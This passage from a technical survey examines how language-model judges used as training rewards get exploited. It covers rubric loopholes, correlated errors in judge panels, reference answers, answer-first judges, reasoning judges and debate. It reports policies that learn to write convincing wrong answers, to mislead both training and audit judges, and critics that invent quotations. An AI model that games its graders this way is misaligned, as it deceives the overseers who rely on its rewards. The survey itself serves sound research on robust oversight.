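In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris. The attacker wrote an answer that placed Paris in Asia and still got full marks, so the repaired rubric also checked the city's location.

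To test the rubrics, the researchers took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and counted how often it scored higher. This happened 70.1% of the time with rubrics written directly from the question, 74.0% with those from the best competing method, and 77.1% with the repaired ones. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a flawed answer, perhaps because a repair based on an imagined defect can penalise good answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer than the originals.

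The researchers then trained three policies with each set of rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track the gap between proxy and true reward during training. The repairs depend on a language model to recognise defects, so its mistakes can end up in the rubrics.

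*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested generated rubrics on questions that have no supported answer. One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based only on documents that contained no such figure. A model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, that the documents did not support any figure, scored 36.

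Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 questions of this kind. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. This happened for 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 especially hard questions, the range was 36% to 98%, but the researchers had chosen those questions because earlier rubrics had failed on them.

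They also tested 45 rubrics based on a list of what an honest answer could and could not claim, and the attacker exploited none of them. This suggests that the judge could apply a good rubric and that the main weakness was how the models wrote theirs. Telling three of the better models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the failures, but 22% to 49% of the hard rubrics could still be exploited.

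These tests do not show how often training would produce the same failures, because the attacker could read the rubric, while a policy normally has to find a weakness by trial and error. The rates also depend on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only this model, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and judge's scores. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

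## Using several graders

Different models can grade the same answers very differently, so developers often use an ensemble, which combines several graders' verdicts by averaging them, taking the majority or requiring unanimity. Examination boards used the same idea long before AI developers did, under the name double marking.

### Double marking

When two examiners mark the same script, the board can average their marks. The gain depends on the reliability of a single marker, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between scripts. If n equally good markers make independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

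reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one marker. Two markers with a reliability of 0.6 reach 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 together, and a third raises this to 0.82. If the total variance of one marker's marks is 1, quality accounts for 0.6 and error for 0.4. Averaging two marks halves the error to 0.2 and leaves the quality at 0.6, and 0.6 / 0.8 is 0.75.

If half the error is shared, perhaps because both markers like neat handwriting, averaging reduces only the other half. The remaining error is 0.3, and reliability rises only to 0.67. The board would probably not notice, because it normally estimates r from the correlation between the two markers. The shared error raises that correlation to 0.8, so the formula would give a reliability of 0.89.

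*Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, covers studies going back to the 1940s. Early research showed impressive gains in reliability from double marking, and in the late 1970s Brooks found that six of 18 examinations surveyed used two or more markers. Later assessments were more cautious. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007), Vidal Rodeiro wrote that double marking seems intuitively to increase reliability, but that this needs to be proved.

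Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports later Ofqual data showing a small overall benefit, which an Ofqual director called "not compelling". But on a 16-mark business studies question, a second examiner lowered the chance of a correct grade by about 2 percentage points. Ofqual also predicted that marking everything three times would take at least 2.5 times as many markers and could lower their quality, whereas the formula assumes equally good markers. If the second marker's errors have more than three times the variance of the first's, the average of their marks is less accurate than the first mark alone.

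Boards can also give each examiner one question instead of whole scripts. According to Ofqual's *Quality of Marking* (2014), examiners who mark large batches of one question are more reliable, because they get to know the mark scheme and the range of answers well. This should also limit the halo effect, since a brilliant answer to one question can't influence the examiner who marks the next.

### How many votes a panel is worth

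For automated judges, researchers usually measure shared error directly. If n judges have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of their verdicts is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between errors, not between marks, so measuring it requires correct answers.

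| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit (1 / r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Gupta and Joshi mention in their survey that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI they chose between two hypotheses, and in RewardBench between two answers to a prompt. The last column gives Kohli's estimate of how accurate the majority would have been if the judges' errors were independent.

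| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. For six of the nine judges, removing just that judge made the panel more accurate.

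Judges may err together just because some questions are hard. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, but difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on MNLI. This probably underestimates the effect of difficulty, because models may be misled by different items than the ones people disagree about. The annotators' majority label is also a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences. But RewardBench has more definite answers, and the error correlation was highest there.

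Established methods of combining votes, such as giving more accurate judges more weight, helped little, closing at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation on MNLI to 0.456. Relying on the best judge usually worked better, but a developer needs labelled answers to find out which judge that is. Gupta and Joshi cite another method that models what the judges have in common. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

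### Stronger judges make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure, which resembles Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers.

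Nine judges also graded 39 models' answers without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, but they suggest that a judge from another model family may not be neutral.

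*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Sharing a developer mattered less in later tests. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between language models and a cheaper, faster kind of judge.

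Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared newer frontier models with small open-weight ones on 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
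| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, because effective votes measure how much the judges add to one another, not how good they are. Adding the five weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes and raised accuracy by 1.5 points, since the two groups tended to fail on different questions. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges had a smaller lead and the mixed panel did best (71.3%, versus 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok).

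Hossain and colleagues did not find out why frontier judges make correlated errors. Training three small models with GRPO slightly lowered the correlation between their errors, so that kind of training alone doesn't seem to explain the correlation among frontier judges.

### Training against a panel

Developers proposed ensembles as a defence against reward hacking before most of these measurements existed. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that ensembles of reward models help limit over-optimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* attributes the failure to eliminate it partly to errors that the members share.

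Pat Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed juries of smaller, varied language models. According to Kohli, these juries outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli sees no conflict with the nine-judge results, because Verga and colleagues compared their jury with the average judge, while Kohli compared the panel with the best one.

Those comparisons used fixed answers. Zhou instead tested a panel on the Qwen3 model that had learned to write convincing wrong answers by training on its own verdicts. The panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model accepted an answer only if all three did. It accepted 44% of the Qwen3 model's wrong answers before that training and 55% after. The 55% comes from the mildest of three training runs, and the average across all three was 65%.

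After training, the panel accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 47%. Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57% alone, so adding the other two barely lowered the rate. The panel also accepted only about 64% of the right answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers are right, it accepts about 128 right answers and 442 wrong ones, so 22% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 20% of all answers.

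A panel helped more when the programs came from a policy that had not trained against any judge. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, while the strictest judge on its own accepted 26%. The unanimous rate was still 2.4 times what would be expected if the judges' errors were independent.

Zhou then used the unanimous panel's verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, so the policy had found more than a separate weakness in each of the three judges. However, the larger judge came from the same family as one of the three, so this result does not show whether an unrelated model would also accept more wrong answers.

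### Why changing the voting rule does not help

Zhou also proves that no monotone voting rule can remove a weakness that all the judges share. A rule is monotone if changing one judge's verdict from reject to accept never changes the panel's verdict from accept to reject. Majority, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights are all monotone.

The proof assumes that wrong answers differ in plausibility, and that no judge becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises. It also assumes that, among equally plausible answers, the judges' verdicts are independent. We can model the verdicts by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each judge, who accepts the answer if the number is no higher than that judge's probability of accepting it. If the answer becomes more plausible while the random numbers stay the same, these probabilities can only rise or stay the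 same. No judge then switches from accept to reject, and neither does the panel if it combines the verdicts by a monotone rule.

A panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer therefore never falls as the answer becomes more plausible. If every judge is almost certain to accept the answer, the panel is too. The table shows this for three judges that each accept 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 95% of convincing ones.

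| Rule | Clumsy wrong answers accepted | Convincing wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 95% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 99% |
| All three must accept | 1% | 86% |

If half the policy's wrong answers are convincing at first, the unanimous panel accepts 43% of all its wrong answers, rising to 86% once training has made them all convincing. The majority rule is worse than a single judge on convincing wrong answers, because the other judges outvote the occasional one that notices the mistake.

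Assuming independent verdicts favors a unanimous panel, because any further agreement among the judges would make it accept more wrong answers. The assumption that the judges share a single scale of plausibility is more debatable. Zhou found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between the judges' acceptances of wrong answers, which is consistent with a shared scale but leaves room for individual differences. If one judge rejected 90% of even the most convincing mistakes, a unanimous panel would accept at most 10% of them. The proof doesn't rule this out, but it shows that a voting rule can't add a check that none of the judges makes.

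### A doubt that survived the vote

Judges can also make the same false rejections. Yue and Vance's strict judges had taught policies to withhold the capitals of former states, and four judges from four developers mostly rejected the same right answers. Of the right answers each judge rejected on PopQA, 76% to 88% were also rejected by at least two of the other three judges.

Yue and Vance therefore trained policies with GRPO on the majority verdict of five judges, set to be as strict as the single judges had been. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states, depending on the policy. After training, the Qwen policy refused to give 85% of the former capitals it had known, and the Llama policy 95%. Qwen's refusal rate was higher than with any of the four single judges, while Llama's was within their range. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey ended in September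 2026, had noted that methods of combining judges were untested in reinforcement learning. This later result suggests that majority voting can fail to reduce the effect of a doubt that the judges share.

### Where several graders do help

Using several graders helps most against random error. If three graders each independently reverse 20% of verdicts, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time. Youden's J rises from 0.60 to 0.79, so the policy gets a clearer signal.

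A panel also dilutes the quirks of a single model, such as a preference for its own style. Suppose one of three judges adds a bonus of 0.3 to answers with a certain opening. If the reward is the average of the three scores, the bonus shrinks to 0.1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula for the trained policy predicts that the opening will spread from 10% of answers to 23%, instead of 69% with that judge alone. If all three judges give the same bonus, it stays at 0.3 in the average. Developers should therefore choose judges that make different errors, and choosing different brands doesn't guarantee this.

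The third use is auditing. Judges kept out of training can expose mistakes that only the training judge makes, because the policy was not selected to please them. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of frontier models exposed a weak judge's mistakes in this way. But an audit can miss errors that the auditors share with the training judge, as Zhou's unused Qwen judge did. Gupta and Joshi also describe a policy trained with reasoning judges that fooled the "gold" judge meant to check it.

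Auditors can also overstate their evidence by counting each judge's vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one set of answers. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was significant when every vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors before relying on their agreement. Some of the money for a large panel could pay for those examples, since five of Kohli's nine judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine.

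## Giving the grader an independent basis for its verdict

If every judge on a panel grades by plausibility, the panel can't detect a wrong answer that looks right to all of them. Researchers have tried giving the judge another basis for its verdict: a correct answer to compare with, its own answer to the question, time to reason, or a critic who argues against the answer being graded.

### Reference answers

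In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge, and on which questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with worked answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out of their analysis the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

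Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, or with a reference answer written by a person. The table gives their agreement with the human graders (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
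|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

These figures are best compared along a row, because kappa also depends on the share of correct answers, which differs between easy and hard questions. Without a reference, the judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. A human reference corrected most of this problem, and with one, the small Qwen model agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did without one. The pattern held when judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with a human one.

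The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that Krumdick and colleagues had deliberately made wrong. Judges with a wrong reference rejected many right answers, though they occasionally identified the mistake and overruled the reference. Wrong references are common in practice. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's references for the 40 questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

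The main drawback is the expert time required. Each finance question took about an hour to write, answer and verify, so 10,000 such questions would take one person more than five years. But each question needs only one reference, however many answers the policy gives to it, and checking a model's answer should take less time than writing one.

A judge with a reference can still be hacked. The judges that Lyu and colleagues tested had the correct answers and still accepted some replies with no content. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when grading their own work than when grading other models', especially when the judge used its own answer as the reference. Their study graded a fixed set of answers and trained no policy, so it didn't test how reliable a judge with a reference remains during training.

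### Answering first

When no correct answer is available, the judge can try to work one out, but telling it to do so achieves little. Zhou took wrong answers from a model that had learned to convince its own judge and gave them to a judge instructed to solve each problem independently and reject when uncertain. That judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then changed the procedure.

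1. The judge sees the problem and the policy's answer.
2. Before making any comparison, it has to write down a final answer of its own.
3. It accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

False acceptances fell to 1.2% when the same model was the judge and could still see the policy's answer. A Llama judge that had to answer first accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. In a stricter version, the judge never sees the policy's answer, and the verdict comes from comparing that answer with the judge's own solution. On all 1,319 test problems, this version accepted 97% of right answers, and it accepted about 1% of wrong ones both before and after the policy had learned to be convincing.

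#### A limit on false acceptances

Zhou proves a bound on the error rate of such a judge. Suppose the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's. In the problem about the children's pictures, the judge can accept the wrong total of 31 only if it gets 31 itself. Every false acceptance is therefore also a mistake by the judge, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong

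The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so if it works independently, it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The measured rates are lower still because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy, and there are many possible mistakes. The limit can also reveal when a judge isn't working independently. If a judge accepts 71.9% of wrong answers, the answers it was shown must have influenced its own, whatever its instructions said.

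The proof needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers. It also assumes that the judge's answer is independent of the policy's. Hiding the policy's answer makes this much more likely than merely asking the judge to write its own answer first. The proof limits only false acceptances. A judge that answers first rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong, so a judge that solves 30% of the problems rejects about 70% of the right answers. If it also repeats the policy's wrong answer 5% of the time, Youden's J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.70 = 0.25. Training would still favour right answers on average, but only weakly, and the policy would get no reward on problems that the judge never solves.

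#### The same check as a training reward

In effect, the judge writes an answer key, much as the untrained model's own vote served as one in Yue and Vance's experiments on abstaining. A policy can exploit such a key only by learning the judge's mistakes, and the policy did not do this when Zhou used the verdict of the hidden-answer judge as the reward. In three runs, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge had accepted a growing share of the wrong answers to the same problems.

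In three more runs, Zhou trained a Gemma policy with a Qwen judge. False acceptances stayed near 0.5%, and the judge's approval rate matched the policy's accuracy almost exactly. This judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so longer reasoning may explain part of the difference.

Neither policy became more accurate. The check stopped the policy from becoming more convincing, but two short rounds of training on 128 problems each did not improve its arithmetic. Even the answer key had added only 3 points in Zhou's earlier control. It is therefore still unknown whether this reward can support a long run in which a policy learns a great deal, or whether the policy would eventually find mistakes that the judge makes consistently. That risk is greater if the policy and judge come from similar models, which tend to make the same errors.

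Programs are harder to grade this way, because two correct programs are seldom identical. A judge that has written its own program must still decide whether the policy's program does the same job, and the bound no longer applies. Zhou tested this by repeating the experiment in which a judge picks its favourite of 16 programs. Having the judge write its own solution first cut the gap between approval and accuracy from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one.

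The judge's work on each problem requires extra computation. If the policy's answer is hidden, the judge can solve a problem once and compare the result with every answer in the group, but if the answer is visible, it has to start again each time.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Many tasks that developers want to grade have no final answer to match. A judge can still reason before it gives a score, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reasoning protects the judge during training.

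Like Gao and colleagues in their work on over-optimisation, they used a stronger model as the standard. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then practised by reinforcement learning with the reward

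1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. Each trained judge then served as the grader for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps.

Nearly every policy ended with almost the highest possible score from its own judge. The table shows how far the reference judge agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Alpha is a statistic related to kappa that suits scores on a scale.

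| Judge used for training | Agreement with reference judge | Did the reference judge also score the policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, scores immediately, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasons, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

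Agreement on fixed answers was again a poor predictor of whether policies would hack a judge. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still hacked it. Two of the reasoning judges had nearly the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, but opposite results. Among judges that scored immediately, larger ones only delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

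The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on short, medium and long reasoning, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the short-reasoning judge hacked it most severely, and only those trained with the long-reasoning judge got consistently high scores from the reference judge.

Those high scores were misleading. The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. The most successful policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to write in a way that misled judges and did not serve the user. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The reference judge still failed to detect the problem after they rewrote its instructions to warn about it.

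The answers also misled GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. It compared the policy's answers with another model's on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. On the creative writing part, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies trained from the other two models scored lower on the benchmark, so the starting model seems to matter.

The apparently successful defence was thus partly a hack of both the training judge and the judge meant to check it. A judge trained to imitate another's reasoning may also inherit its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy could then exploit the original. This would explain why training on the reference judge's reasoning was essential to the high scores, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. It also doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. A policy needed several hundred more steps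 to find a weakness in these judges, and a developer might have stopped before then.

A reasoning judge takes a lot of compute because it has to reason about every answer. Liu and colleagues gave the judge and the policy 32 graphics processors each for about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time took roughly six times as long.

### Debate

In debate, a second model with an incentive to find mistakes criticises the answer, and the judge reads both the answer and the criticism before deciding, rather than only reasoning harder on its own. Kenton and colleagues designed their experiment to test this remedy, after their Gemini policy had hacked a weaker Gemini judge on competition-style mathematics. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

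Each debate works as follows.

1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same network, with a different prompt, acts as the critic and writes a short criticism of the solution.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solution's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six verdicts favour the solution, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

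Training improves the network in both roles, but the developers keep only the first step afterwards. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate, so it doesn't have to be fair. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie. In some runs the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first but rarely by the end, because its reward depended only on winning.

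#### Results

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with an answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having an answer key. The gain is modest, and these figures come from only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. More usefully, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak, so developers without an answer key would not have to stop training at the right moment.

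Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and the judge increasingly accepted the policy's claims without checking them. With a critic, it kept working through the solution step by step, and its verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before.

Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by restricting its reasoning and replies. A single criticism protected this judge less than it protected the normal one. Letting the policy reply to the criticism raised accuracy almost to the level reached in ordinary debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

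Two simpler approaches made policies hack the judge faster. One had the judge choose the better of two solutions, and the other required policies to write solutions in short numbered steps.

#### When debate fails

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that right and wrong solutions then earn nearly the same reward, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The successful runs penalised criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, but this penalty also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake at length.

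Even within the limit, the critic relied partly on bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations. To check whether the critic was unable to do better, Kenton and colleagues trained it with the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The difficulty therefore lies at least partly with the judge.

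Similar experiments have turned out less well. Kenton and colleagues describe one by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. They suspect the problems were too easy, since the policy could already solve most of them and the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The effect of debate may therefore depend on the balance between policy, critic and judge.

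In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They had one model solve programming or logic problems and a weaker one judge the solutions, without training any of the models. They compared debate with a procedure in which the stronger model argued for its own solution unopposed.

| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
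|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with a large gain, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. There were only five pairings, and the stronger critic and the checking judge always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

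Debate had no significant effect with the gpt-oss critic, even though the critic had a general advantage in ability: it could solve 68% of the problems and its judge 59%. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test in advance whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, which matches what Kenton and colleagues found with their normal judge.

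Debate makes training slower and more complicated. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Separate networks for the two roles would avoid interference between them but double the memory required.

### Requirements, and the problem of open-ended writing

The remedies need different things, so the choice depends largely on what a developer has.

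| Remedy | Labels | Extra computing | Models required | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | One checked answer per question | Little | Even a small judge can benefit | Partly suitable |
| Answering first | None for the reward, some to measure the judge's accuracy | One solution per question, or one per answer if the judge sees the answer | A judge that can solve most of the problems | Unsuitable in its present form |
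| Reasoning judge | Many scores from a reference judge | About as much as the policy uses | A stronger model whose reasoning is available | Tested, and policies hacked it |
| Debate | None for the reward | A criticism for each solution, eight verdicts, and more training steps | A critic better than the judge at finding mistakes | Possible but untested |

For questions with one checkable answer, a correct reference is the safest basis for a verdict. Having the judge answer first is an easy substitute if it can solve the problems. Debate is most attractive when the policy is better than any available judge, because a judge that answers first would then reject many of the policy's right answers, while a critic can draw on the policy's own ability.

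An essay has no final line to match, but a reference essay can still supply facts that a good answer should contain. References helped judges grade medical conversations in work by Gunjal and colleagues. But a good essay may share little with the reference, so the judge must again decide for itself how much each difference matters. Zhou proposes that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the answer. Nobody has yet shown that this protects as well as committing to an answer does, and a rubric can leave out what its writer didn't anticipate.

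Debate could in principle apply to any kind of writing, since a critic can object to a weak argument as easily as to a wrong sum. But in mathematics the judge can check an objection by redoing the step. Without such a check, Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones. To test debate on open-ended tasks, they suggest training a small policy with a small judge, then treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as correct. Liu and colleagues' experiment had almost exactly this design, and its stronger judge gave high scores to a policy that had learned to mislead it, so people would also have to read a sample of the answers.
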